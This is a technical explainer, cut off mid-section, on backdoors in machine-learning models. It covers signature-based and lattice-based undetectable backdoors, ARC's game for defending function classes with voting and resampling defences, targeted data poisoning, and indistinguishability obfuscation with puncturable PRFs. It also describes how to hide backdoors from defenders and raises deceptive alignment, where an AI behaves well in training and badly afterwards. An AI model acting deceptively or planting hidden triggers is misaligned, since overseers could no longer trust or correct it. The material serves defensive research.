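# Indistinguishability obfuscation and backdoors that no efficient defender can detect

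## Backdoors, circuits and what counts as an efficient defender

A backdoor is a change to a program or machine-learning model that alters its output on a rare input, called the trigger, and leaves its output the same on almost all other inputs. Security engineers have worried about backdoors in software and encryption standards for decades. Backdoors are a greater concern in machine learning because organisations often use models that somebody else trained, and people can learn very little from a model's weights (the numbers set during training) about what it will do on an untested input.

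Most research on machine learning backdoors is experimental. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) warns that such work can become a cycle in which one group publishes a detector and another publishes a backdoor that evades it. The paper instead uses cryptographic proofs, which show that nobody with realistic computing power can do a certain thing, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard. Such proofs usually protect the honest party, but in this case they protect the attacker.

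Two years later, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proved in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that, for a very broad class of programs, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient defender can detect, even when given the complete program and the input that triggers the backdoor. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist, a modest assumption explained below, and that indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong method of scrambling programs, exists too.

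### A bank and its loan model

In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a bank buys a loan-approval model from an outside firm. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) retells the example with a consultancy as the seller. The model takes in an application (name, age, income, address, amount requested) and outputs a decision. The bank tests the model on past applications that it withheld from the firm, finds it accurate and starts using it. But the firm has made the model approve any application whose least significant digits fit a secret pattern. For a fee, it tells customers how to change the requested amount slightly so that the loan is approved. The bank's accuracy test has almost no chance of exposing this, since hardly any genuine application fits the pattern by accident.

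Here f is the original function, the model before the firm's change, and f* is the backdoored function. In the bank's case, the firm can turn any application into a trigger by editing it, so f* has very many triggers, though they make up a vanishingly small share of all possible inputs. ARC's theory concerns a single trigger x*, drawn at random.

### Functions and circuits

A proof about every possible defender needs an exact definition of a model. The usual choice is a function that takes a string of n bits and returns one bit. The loan model fits this definition easily because a computer already stores the application as bits, and the model returns 1 to approve and 0 to refuse. Models that return more than one bit fit less neatly, but one can read their outputs one bit at a time, as ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* suggests.

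A function class is a set of functions that share a form of description, such as decision trees or polynomials. The class matters because both f and f* must belong to it. An attacker who has to deliver a small decision tree has far fewer ways to hide a backdoor than one who may deliver any program.

The broad class in ARC's theorem consists of polynomial-size Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which computes the AND, OR or NOT of the bits that reach it. The n input bits enter at one end and the answer comes out at the other. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³.

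Circuits can stand for neural networks because each can simulate the other. The simplest artificial neuron, the perceptron, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. A neuron with two inputs of weight 1 computes AND if its threshold is 2 and OR if its threshold is 1. A single input with weight −1 and threshold 0 gives NOT. Goldwasser and colleagues use such neurons to turn any circuit whose gates take a bounded number of inputs into a perceptron network of the same depth. Kalavasis and colleagues also convert networks into circuits by rounding the network's real numbers to a finite precision, which introduces a small error. ARC treats the two as essentially equal in what they can express, but this doesn't imply that ordinary training on loan data would ever produce the network in question.

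### What the bank can see, and what it can attempt

With black-box access, the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, as when the firm runs the model on its own servers. With white-box access, the bank has the complete description of the model, including every weight or gate. Both terms refer here to the defender's access, although papers on attacks often use them for the attacker's.

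Suppose the firm picks a 128-bit password and adds a rule to the model that approves any application whose least significant bits contain the password. Black-box testing will not find this crude backdoor, but white-box inspection finds it at once, as Kalavasis and colleagues observe, because the password is in the code. Anyone who reads the password there can also use it.

The bank can also choose among three tasks. In static detection, it decides whether the model has a backdoor without seeing a suspect application. In runtime detection, it decides whether an application it has received is the model's trigger, and if it seems to be, a loan officer can take over. In removal, the bank processes the model or its inputs so that any backdoor stops working, without having to decide whether there is one.

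A defender who fails at one task may still succeed at another. A bank that cannot tell whether its model has a backdoor may still notice the model handling a particular application strangely. At runtime the defender also sees the input, which is the most incriminating evidence if it contains the trigger. Christiano and colleagues consider runtime detection sufficient when the attacker has only one chance to tamper, because a defender who can flag triggers as they arrive in effect has the last move.

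### Efficient, negligible, indistinguishable

With unlimited time, a bank could run the model on every possible application and look for absurd approvals. Even if applications were only 128 bits long, there would be 2^128 of them, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a machine that checked a billion billion every second would need about ten trillion years. Cryptographers therefore ask what efficient algorithms can do, meaning algorithms whose running time grows at most as a fixed power of the input length or of the security parameter. The security parameter is a number, often the key length, that the designer of a scheme chooses. Joy of Cryptography's *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations* (2021), a textbook chapter, compares it to a knob, because turning it up makes the work of trying every key grow exponentially.

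The same arithmetic shows why a chance of 2^-128 is small enough to ignore in a theorem. One random guess at the firm's password succeeds with a probability of about 3 × 10^-39, and after a billion billion guesses the probability of success is still about 3 × 10^-21.

A quantity that depends on n is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. So 1/2^n is negligible and 1/n^10 is not. At n = 128, 1/n^10 is only about 10^-21, but an efficient algorithm with that chance of success per attempt can try n^10 times, and then it will probably succeed. If the chance is 1/2^n, the overall chance of success remains negligible after any polynomial number of attempts. Because the definition only describes what happens as n grows, a theorem that relies on it does not by itself establish how large n must be to keep a real bank from detecting an attacker's backdoor.

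Suppose next that an algorithm A receives a sample Z from one of two distributions, P or Q, and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is

|Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from P] − Pr[A(Z) = 1 when Z comes from Q]|.

An algorithm that ignores Z has advantage 0, and one that always recognises the source has advantage 1. P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm has at most a negligible advantage. In static detection, P is the distribution of models that honest training would produce, and Q is the distribution of backdoored ones. The comparison has to be between distributions because a trivial algorithm with the answer written into it can distinguish any two fixed models that differ, and its success is not evidence that backdoors can be detected.

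Proofs of indistinguishability must start from the assumption that some problem is hard. The weakest such assumption in general use is that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Multiplication of two large primes is the familiar candidate. The product is quick to compute, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes from it on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so everything built on them is conditional.

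Cryptographers can build a digital signature scheme from any one-way function. The signer generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. She uses the signing key to compute a string, called a signature, for any message, and anyone with the verification key can check that the signature fits the message. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature on a new message, except with negligible probability, even after obtaining signatures on many other messages of its choice.

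### The 2022 backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues replace the crude backdoor's password with a signature check. The backdoored model splits an application into three parts: the main content w, a single bit y and a block σ of n bits. If σ is a valid signature on w and y together, the model outputs the decision that y encodes. Otherwise it outputs what the original model would. The firm keeps the signing key. To doctor an application, it writes the decision it wants into y and the matching signature into σ, which changes at most n + 1 bits.

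Without that key, the bank cannot find even one application on which f and f* differ, because finding one would mean forging a signature. The bank therefore cannot detect the backdoor with black-box queries. The construction works for every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that a bank with thousands of doctored applications in its files still cannot make a new one.

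A bank with white-box access to the model can discover the backdoor because it can see a signature verifier running beside the classifier, which is unusual in a loan model. The bank still could not create a trigger, but it could run the verifier on each incoming application to catch every trigger at runtime.

Goldwasser and colleagues have a narrower result on hiding backdoors from white-box inspection, for a training method called random Fourier features. The method produces a network with one hidden layer, in which each unit computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. The hidden weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and training sets only the weights that combine the cosines into a decision. A dishonest firm can follow this method on the bank's own data and change only the random draws, taking these weights from a distribution with a hidden periodic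 pattern along a secret direction. Adding a secret vector to an application then flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the decision.

Under a standard assumption about the hardness of lattice problems, no efficient algorithm can tell such a model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data. Proof that the firm had run the training algorithm correctly would not make the bank safer unless it also had a guarantee that the randomness was genuine. This backdoor has a weakness that the signature version lacks. The secret vector is the same for every application, so anyone who obtains one application before and after the doctoring can subtract one from the other to get the key.

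Goldwasser and colleagues summarized their findings by saying that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. That claim is too broad for white-box inspection. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the two white-box constructions in the 2022 paper, one based on lattices and the other on random ReLU units (a common type of artificial neuron), have only one hidden layer. The key may also give the firm less of an advantage than it seemed to. Any classifier may have some inputs that it misclassifies after a small edit, and the 2022 analysis did not compare the firm's edits with those an outsider could find unaided. In the lattice-based construction, according to Bogdanov and colleagues, an efficient outsider can outperform the firm.

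The paper's own construction works for deep networks if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses its input and the later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The honest and backdoored models are then so close in distribution that even an algorithm with unlimited time gains only a small advantage in telling them apart, although the bound is not negligible in the technical sense. Unlike in the loan story, the secret lets its owner shift any input to a distant one that the model maps to nearly the same output. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find even one such pair without the secret.

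### From the model alone to the model and the input

In all of these undetectability results, the defender studies the model without seeing a suspect input. The signature backdoor shows how much can change once the input arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues also described a defence that can be used at that stage. It averages the model's answers over randomly perturbed copies of the application, and it works under certain smoothness conditions if the firm's edits are small enough. ARC concluded that a statically undetectable backdoor can still be detectable at runtime, which is why Christiano and colleagues built their theory around runtime detection.

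ARC was also motivated by its interest in deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training but badly on inputs with clues that training is over. It studies backdoors as an analogy for this. A developer worried about deceptive alignment would like to know in advance whether the model will behave this way, but could make do with detecting the dangerous input when it arrives.

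The defender now has everything the bank could reasonably ask for: the full description of the model and the input, which here is the application itself. That is enough for some function classes, but for others an attacker can still fool the defender.

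## The game that defines whether a function class can be defended

Christiano and colleagues use a game to define which function classes an attacker can exploit. They fix a function class F and a small number ε, which limits how often the backdoored function may differ from the original. The defender commits to a detection method, the attacker studies it, and the game then proceeds as follows.

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution D over n-bit inputs and an original function f from F.
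2. A random draw from D settles the trigger x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f*, which must also belong to F.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender gets: either f with a fresh random input x from D, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender accepts the pair as ordinary or rejects it as backdoored.

The backdoored function is ε-valid if

f*(x*) ≠ f(x*) and Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, where x is a random draw from D.

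If f* breaks either condition, the defender wins whenever the coin selects f*, whatever the defender answers. The attacker therefore gains nothing by handing over f unchanged or a function that differs from f on many inputs.

In the bank's case, D is the stream of genuine loan applications. With ε = 1/100,000, the backdoored model may decide differently from the original on at most one application in 100,000. The bank receives the value of ε, one application and the full description of one model. It can also draw further random applications from D and run the model it received on them, but it never sees the other model.

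The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single detection method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Random guessing achieves a confidence of 1/2. For models that output a number, such as a credit score, Christiano and colleagues suggest a variant in which f and f* must differ by at least 1 at the trigger, while their expected squared difference stays below ε.

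### Why the order of moves matters

An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for two functions that agree on most inputs and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. Either function could then be the original and the other the backdoored one, so ARC concludes that the defender could in general do no better than chance. The trigger is drawn at random in the second move to break this symmetry.

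The trigger must be random, and the attacker must also commit to f before seeing it. Christiano and colleagues show this with indicator functions, each of which returns 1 on a single input and 0 on every other. Let F contain all 2^n of them and let D be uniform. If the attacker could see x* before choosing either function, it could choose f to be the indicator of x* and f* to be the indicator of some other random point. The two functions differ on only two of the 2^n inputs, so f* is ε-valid for any ε ≥ 2/2^n.

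The defender now receives the indicator of a random point and an unrelated random input for either outcome of the coin flip. Since the two cases look exactly alike, no method can do better than guessing, even with unlimited time. The attacker has in effect removed a backdoor instead of inserting one, because f was the function that behaved unusually at x*.

This trick fails under the real rules because the attacker has to choose f before x* is drawn at random. If f is the indicator of a point a, then x* is almost certainly a different point. In that case f(x*) = 0, and the only function in the class that returns 1 at x* is the indicator of x*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function returns 1 on the given input. It loses only if x* = a, which has probability 1/2^n.

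### VC dimension and the statistical theorem

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some function in the class produces that assignment. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

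The class of loan models that approve everyone whose income exceeds some cut-off has VC dimension 1. For any single applicant, some models in the class approve and others refuse, but no model approves the lower earner of two applicants and refuses the higher earner. The indicator functions also have VC dimension 1, because none of them returns 1 on two different inputs. The class of all functions on n bits shatters the entire input space, so its VC dimension is 2^n.

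Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class of VC dimension d, the best confidence any defender can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)).

Θ means "up to constant factors", and the proof gives the constants. Some method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and for any method, some attacker limits that probability to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. Neither bound falls below 1/2. Confidence therefore approaches 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d. The defence works by learning f, which is why its confidence depends on the VC dimension, which also governs how many examples a learner needs.

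### Predicting what the original function would have done

The defender receives a function f′ and an input x′. If it knew f(x′), where f is the original function, it could compare that value with f′(x′). The two values are equal if f′ is the original function, and they differ if f′ is a valid backdoored function and x′ is its trigger.

The defender doesn't have f, but f′ agrees with f almost everywhere. So the defender draws random inputs from D, labels them with f′, and predicts the label of x′ from these examples instead of using f′(x′).

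Christiano and colleagues make the prediction with the one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, which is described in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022). The algorithm takes m − 1 examples and adds x′, giving m inputs. It lists every labelling of these inputs that some function in F produces, and draws an edge between any two labellings that differ on exactly one input. It then directs each edge so that no labelling has more than d outgoing edges, which is always possible in a class of VC dimension d.

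The m − 1 known labels leave at most two candidate labellings, which differ only at x′. If there are two, an arrow runs from one to the other, and the method predicts the label that the labelling at the arrow's head gives x′. It errs only when the arrow leads out of the true labelling. At most d arrows lead out of the true labelling, each for a different one of the m inputs. Since all m inputs are independent draws from D, x′ is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance of an error is at most d/m.

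That figure is an average over samples. Aden-Ali and colleagues proved that for many classes, including half-planes, some permissible choices of arrows give an error far above average on samples that are common enough to matter. This does not affect the backdoor defence, because its proof uses only the average.

### Why the defender takes a vote

When f′ is backdoored, a single prediction can go wrong in two ways. With probability at most (m − 1)ε, the sample is contaminated, meaning it contains an input on which f and f* disagree, so the defender learns from a false label. With probability at most d/m, the sample is clean but the prediction at x* is still wrong. A larger sample makes contamination more likely and wrong predictions from clean samples less likely. If the defender made only one prediction, the best sample size would bound its overall error at about √(2dε).

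The defender does better by repeating the procedure r times with fresh samples and taking a majority vote, rejecting if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′). Once f* and x* are fixed, whether one sample is contaminated is independent of the others. With m just above 1/(5ε), each sample has at most a 1/5 chance of being contaminated. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, the chance that a quarter or more of the samples are contaminated is then at most e^(−r/200), which the defender can make as small as needed by increasing r.

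Voting does not remove wrong predictions from clean samples in the same way, because every vote concerns the same input x′ and the method may err on some inputs for nearly every sample. The proof therefore uses Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k. The average share of wrong predictions is at most d/m, so the chance that a quarter or more are wrong is at most 4d/m. The majority can be wrong about a trigger only if at least a quarter of the votes fail through contamination or at least a quarter fail through wrong prediction.

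If f′ is the original function, there is no contamination to worry about, and the majority is wrong with probability at most 2d/m. Averaging over the coin toss bounds the defender's error by

3d/m + ½e^(−r/200).

With VC dimension 100 and ε = 10^-5, each vote uses 20,000 random inputs, and the chance that they include a disagreement is at most 20,000 × 10^-5, or 1/5. The first term of the bound is about 3 × 100/20,000 = 1.5%, and 1,250 votes bring the second below 0.1%, so the defender wins at least 98.4% of the time. A single prediction with the best sample size, about 4,500 inputs, would have an error bound of roughly 4.5%. Voting's relative advantage grows for rarer backdoors, because its bound shrinks in proportion to ε, while the single-prediction bound shrinks with the square root of ε.

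The 1,250 votes use 25 million random inputs in total. The bank could label them by running the model, but it would need that many applications drawn from D. The prediction method also takes exponential time because it searches for suitable arrows. ARC still considers an unlimited defender worth studying, since slow methods sometimes have faster approximations that work well in practice.

### From poisoned data to backdoored functions

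Christiano and colleagues adapted the vote from Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), who study a different kind of tampering in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*. There the attacker replaces a fraction η of a learner's training examples to cause an error on one particular input. They give the example of a loan applicant who tampers with the bank's training data to get his own application approved. As in the backdoor game, the target input is drawn at random and known to the attacker.

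Their learner splits n training examples into about 7ηn separate batches, trains a model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. The attacker can alter only ηn examples, so it can corrupt at most about a seventh of the models. Batches that are too small produce inaccurate models, while batches that are too large leave so few models that the attacker can corrupt a large share of them. With the right batch size, the error is at most a constant times dη, and Hanneke and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

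Defending against backdoors is easier in one respect, because the defender can query f′ for labels on as many new inputs as it can draw instead of having to divide a fixed and partly corrupted dataset.

Both results rely on the original function belonging to the class that the defender is learning. In data poisoning, dropping this condition makes the error much larger. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that when no function in the class fits the data perfectly, the best achievable excess error (the error beyond that of the best function in the class) rises to about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and η = 10^-5, ignoring constants, that is about 3% instead of 0.1%.

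### How the attacker keeps confidence below 1

The matching limit on the defender comes from an attacker who takes a set of d inputs that F shatters and singles out one of them, s. The attacker gives probability ε to each of the other d − 1 inputs and the remaining probability to s. (If ε is above 1/(d − 1), the attacker spreads the probability evenly over the others and gives s none.) For f, the attacker picks a function that returns 0 at s and random bits on the rest of the set. When the trigger x* arrives, the attacker chooses a function in F that differs from f at x* and agrees with f on the rest of the set, which exists because F shatters the set.

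Flipping one bit of a random string leaves it random. The defender therefore cannot tell f from f*, and the other labels give no information about the correct label at x*. The attacker has no valid move if the trigger is s. The trigger is some other point with probability (d − 1)ε, and then the defender can only guess, so it loses half of those games. In the numerical example, this caps the defender's confidence at about 99.95%, so the optimum lies between 98.5% and 99.95%.

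For a neural network, d can be very large. According to *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017), a piecewise linear network with W weights in L layers has a VC dimension of order W·L·log W when L is much smaller than W. With a million weights in ten layers, d is about 140 million if the unknown constant is 1. For the voting proof to guarantee 99% confidence, ε would then have to be around 5 × 10^-12 or smaller. If D is uniform, a backdoor that responds to a single 128-bit string has an ε of 2^-128, which is far below this limit. ARC also notes that such theoretical bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks. If networks learn from fewer examples than the bounds suggest, the defence can tolerate a larger ε.

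### Resampling near the given function

The defender can also avoid learning from scratch. Christiano and colleagues analyse a method that draws one random function h from the neighbourhood of f′, with probability proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m · |h − f′|).

Here P is a prior distribution over the class, |h − f′| is the probability that h and f′ disagree on a draw from D, and m now sets how tightly the draw concentrates around f′. This is called a Boltzmann distribution. The defender accepts if h(x′) = f′(x′) and rejects otherwise. Because f and f* are at most ε apart, replacing one with the other changes the probability of any h by a factor of at most e^(2mε). With m = 1/ε that factor is about 7.4, so the attacker's edit has limited influence on the draw. For a suitable prior and ε ≤ 1/(2d), the error is at most of order dε·log(1/(dε)), slightly worse than with voting. The learner that Chornomaz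 and colleagues use against poisoned data similarly chooses a function at random, with exponentially less weight on functions that fit the data badly.

Christiano and colleagues find resampling more promising than voting as a defense against real backdoors. Resampling needs only one draw, while voting needs many rounds of learning. A defender might approximate resampling by adding random noise to the model's weights.

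### Is a random trigger a fair restriction?

The rules favor the attacker in some ways, since it knows the detection method and chooses both D and f. But it must build its backdoor around a randomly drawn trigger, a handicap that many plausible attackers would not face. The firm in the loan story, for example, builds the backdoor first and then edits applications to fit it. An application with a secret 128-bit password in its last digits is not a typical draw from the bank's genuine applications, and D may give it almost no probability.

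Both defences can fail against such a trigger. The bound d/m is an average over inputs from D, so the prediction can be wrong every time on an input that D almost never produces. In the resampling defence, the limit on the attacker's influence, the factor e^(2mε), holds at every input, including one that the attacker selects. The defender needs a random trigger only to be confident that functions drawn from around the original f would usually agree with f at x*. If they agreed with f at every input rather than at most inputs, the defence would work even if the attacker chose the trigger.

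ARC calls the random trigger "a much simpler proxy" for the asymmetry it wants to capture. In deceptive alignment, the trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is still in training, so it doesn't resemble a random draw. ARC suspects that the voting defence exploits this flaw in the analogy, and adds that a newly trained model might well develop the same problem as the old one. It suggests constraining the attacker in other ways, such as letting it choose a trigger that meets a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check, requiring that f be learned from a dataset, or limiting the attacker's computing power.

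Requiring the attacker to use a random trigger makes the theorem less reassuring to defenders, but it strengthens any result in the attacker's favour. An attacker who is free to choose the trigger could still pick it at random and do at least as well, so the impossibility theorem for polynomial-size circuits also covers attackers with that freedom.

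## Indistinguishability obfuscation and puncturable pseudorandom functions

The proof that no efficient defender can protect polynomial-size circuits requires an attacker who can hand over a complete circuit without revealing how it works. An obfuscator makes this possible. It is a randomised algorithm that takes a circuit C and outputs a circuit O(C) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. Programmers have long scrambled code to slow down anyone who wants to copy it, but without a proof that a patient reader can't work out what it does.

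### The black-box ideal

Ideally, reading the obfuscated circuit would be no more informative than querying a sealed machine. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, made this idea precise in work they first presented in 2001. They call an obfuscator a virtual black box if, for every efficient algorithm A that reads O(C), there is an efficient algorithm S that can only query C and does almost as well. That is, the difference

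|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S outputs 1 after querying C]|

is negligible in the size of C. Here A outputs a single bit, which keeps the requirement weak. If A could output a longer string, it could output O(C) itself, and S could not produce a working copy of a function that is hard to learn from queries.

Among its many uses, a virtual black box could turn a secret-key cipher into a public-key one. The key's owner would put it into an encryption program, obfuscate the program and publish it. Everyone could then encrypt messages, but only the owner could decrypt them. According to Barak and colleagues, Diffie and Hellman gave this idea as a reason to believe that public-key cryptography was possible, before anyone had a candidate scheme.

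For some functions the ideal is easy to achieve. If a loan model only compares income with a cut-off stored in 32 bits, anyone with black-box access can find the cut-off with about 32 well-chosen queries and then write out the whole program, so seeing the code would tell them nothing more. A counterexample therefore has to use functions that nobody can learn exactly from queries.

### A program that reads its own code

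Barak and colleagues start with two programs, C and D, which contain the same two random k-bit strings, α and β.

- C returns β on the input α, and k zeros on every other input.
- D takes the code of a program as input and runs it on α. It returns 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise. (D stops after a fixed polynomial number of steps, in case the program never halts.)

Someone who can only query the two programs learns almost nothing. To get a non-zero answer from C she must guess α, and to get a 1 from D she must submit a program that happens to map α to β. If somebody swapped C for a program Z that returns zeros on every input, she would almost certainly not notice.

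Someone who holds the code can run D with C's code as input. Obfuscation preserves what both programs do, so D returns 1. If Z replaces C, D returns 1 only if β is all zeros, which has probability 2^-k. A single run therefore distinguishes C from Z, whichever obfuscator was used.

Barak and colleagues get a counterexample with one program instead of two by joining C and D into a program F with an extra input bit. F behaves like C when the bit is 0 and like D when it is 1. The attacker takes the obfuscated F, fixes the bit to 0 to get a program that computes C and to 1 to get one that computes D, and runs the second program on the code of the first.

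A circuit accepts inputs of one fixed length, so the obfuscated C may be too long to give to D as input. Barak and colleagues solve this with encryption. Their modified D outputs the bits of α in encrypted form. Given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, it also returns the gate's encrypted output. Anyone who has C's code can thus run C on the encrypted α gate by gate, however large C is. If the final result is an encryption of β, D reveals α. A person without C's code has no gates to run and sees only encrypted bits.

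The encryption requires one-way functions. But an efficient virtual-black-box obfuscator would provide one, so efficient obfuscators of this kind cannot exist, whether or not one-way functions exist. Barak and colleagues also show that, if one-way functions exist, virtual-black-box obfuscation remains impossible even if the obfuscator has unlimited time or is allowed a small chance of error on each input. If factoring is hard, the result holds even for circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates, which are the perceptrons described earlier.

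The counterexample is contrived, as its inventors acknowledge, and it does not show that every program leaks its secrets. Cryptographers can still seek virtual black-box obfuscation for restricted classes of programs or accept a weaker guarantee for all programs, as Wichs and Zirdelis note in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*. Indistinguishability obfuscation takes the second approach.

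### The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues proposed indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) in the same paper. An indistinguishability obfuscator O must satisfy three conditions.

1. For every circuit C, O(C) computes the same function as C.
2. The size of O(C) is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of C.
3. For every efficient algorithm A there is a negligible function μ such that, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ that have the same size k and compute the same function,

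|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ μ(k).

The obfuscator O makes random choices, so O(C₁) and O(C₂) are distributions over circuits. The definition does not limit O's running time, but O must also be efficient for use in cryptography.

Waters and Sahai (2013), in *How to Use Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, illustrate the definition with the formulas a(b + c) and ab + ac. If multiplication stands for AND and addition for OR, both formulas return 1 on the same three of the eight inputs: 101, 110 and 111. The circuit for a(b + c) has two gates, and the one for ab + ac has three. Adding a third gate to the smaller circuit, which computes the OR of the circuit's output with itself, makes the sizes equal.

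After obfuscation, no efficient reader should be able to tell which of the two formulas was obfuscated. She can still work out all eight outputs, because iO hides only the choice among equivalent ways of computing the function. For circuits of three gates, "negligible" means little, but padding both circuits with idle gates can increase security.

The self-referring program does not contradict this definition. Every circuit that computes the same function leaks the program's secret, so the leak does not help a reader tell two such circuits apart.

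An obfuscator with unlimited time could meet the definition by listing all circuits of C's size in a fixed order and outputting the first one that computes the same function as C. Equivalent circuits of equal size would then produce identical outputs. Achieving iO in polynomial time is difficult, and a later section discusses whether the known constructions do so securely.

### Why iO is the best possible obfuscation

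Suppose another obfuscator R hides a secret in C. R may be slow, and we may not know how to build it. Let O be an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator (iO), and add idle gates to C until it is as large as R(C). The padded C and R(C) have the same size and compute the same function, so by the definition of iO, no efficient algorithm can distinguish O(padded C) from O(R(C)).

If a reader could extract the secret from O(padded C), she could therefore also extract it from O(R(C)). Anyone who holds R(C) can run O on it, so she could then extract the secret from R(C) as well. But R(C) hides the secret, so O(padded C) must hide it too.

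Barak and colleagues prove a version of this for pairs of circuits, assuming the size of R(C) depends only on the size of C. If R makes two circuits hard to tell apart, then applying O to padded copies makes them almost as hard to tell apart. For this reason, cryptographers call iO best-possible obfuscation. It may still give poor protection, since O need not hide a secret that every obfuscator would reveal.

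The definition of iO gives no direct guarantee about two circuits that differ on even one input. For example, one circuit might return 1 only on a secret password, while another always returns 0. An obfuscator with unlimited time could find the first equivalent circuit, as above, and then use idle gates to write into it the first input on which the function returns 1. This obfuscator would still produce the same output for equivalent circuits, so it would satisfy the definition, but anyone who read the obfuscated password circuit could learn the password.

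An efficient indistinguishability obfuscator cannot reveal this much if a better obfuscator exists, but relying on this requires first showing that one does. Barak and colleagues also define a stronger notion, differing-inputs obfuscation, which covers such pairs directly: anyone who can tell the two obfuscated circuits apart can also find an input on which they differ. Christiano and colleagues use ordinary indistinguishability obfuscation, combined with a special kind of keyed function.

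### Pseudorandom functions and the tree construction

A pseudorandom function (PRF) is a function F_K that is easy to compute with the secret key K and looks random without it. More precisely, an algorithm can query either F_K, for a randomly chosen K, or a truly random function, without being told which. F is a PRF if every efficient algorithm has at most a negligible advantage in telling the two apart. A truly random function from 128-bit inputs to single bits would need a table of 2^128 entries, whereas a PRF can replace the table with a 128-bit key.

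This guarantee holds only against adversaries with black-box access. Anyone who receives an ordinary circuit for F_K can read K in it, and obfuscation does not always help. Barak and colleagues construct PRFs whose key anyone can efficiently compute from any program that evaluates the function. One can remove from the key the information needed to evaluate F_K at a chosen input, rather than hide the whole key. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali's tree construction from the 1980s makes this easy.

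The construction starts from a length-doubling pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a random k-bit string s, called a seed, into 2k bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random bits. Cryptographers can build such a generator from any one-way function. G₀(s) denotes the left half of G(s), and G₁(s) denotes the right half.

Now imagine a binary tree with the key K as the seed at its root. Each node's seed s gives its left child the seed G₀(s) and its right child the seed G₁(s). The path from the root names each node, with 0 for a left turn and 1 for a right turn. The function's value on an input x is the seed at the leaf named x, so for three-bit inputs

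F_K(101) = G₁(G₀(G₁(K))).

The tree for 128-bit inputs has 2^128 leaves, but computing one value takes only 128 applications of G, one for each level. If the function should return a single bit, it can return the first bit of the leaf's seed.

### Puncturing the key at 101

A puncturable PRF has an additional procedure that takes K and a point x* and produces a punctured key, K{x*}, which gives the correct value everywhere except at x*. In the three-bit tree, the path to 101 passes through the nodes 1 and 10. The key punctured at 101 omits the seeds at the root and along this path, and contains the seed of the sibling at each level.

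| Seed in the punctured key | Inputs whose values it gives |
|---|---|
| Node 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
| Node 11 | 110, 111 |
| Node 100 | 100 |

The three seeds give seven of the eight values. With n-bit inputs, the punctured key contains n seeds. For 128-bit inputs and 128-bit seeds, the key is two kilobytes and gives all but one of the 2^128 values.

The holder of these seeds can see which input is missing. What she cannot learn is the value there. Let x* be a point chosen without knowledge of K, and let u be a random string of the same length as F_K(x*). The security guarantee is that, for every efficient algorithm A, the difference

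|Pr[A(x*, K{x*}, F_K(x*)) = 1] − Pr[A(x*, K{x*}, u) = 1]|

is negligible. If F_K returns a single bit, nobody efficient can guess the missing bit noticeably more often than half the time.

### The hybrid argument

Cryptographers prove this guarantee with a hybrid argument. They connect the two distributions they want to compare by a chain of intermediate distributions, called hybrids, and show that no efficient algorithm can tell neighbours apart. An algorithm's advantage in distinguishing the two ends of the chain is at most the sum of its advantages in distinguishing neighbours. For example, if the chain has three steps and the advantage at each is at most 2^-80, the advantage between the ends is at most 3 × 2^-80. The number of steps must be at most polynomial, because exponentially many negligible advantages could add up to a large one.

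In the three-bit case, a reader receives the seeds at nodes 0, 11 and 100, and the value at 101. The chain replaces these four strings with random ones in three steps.

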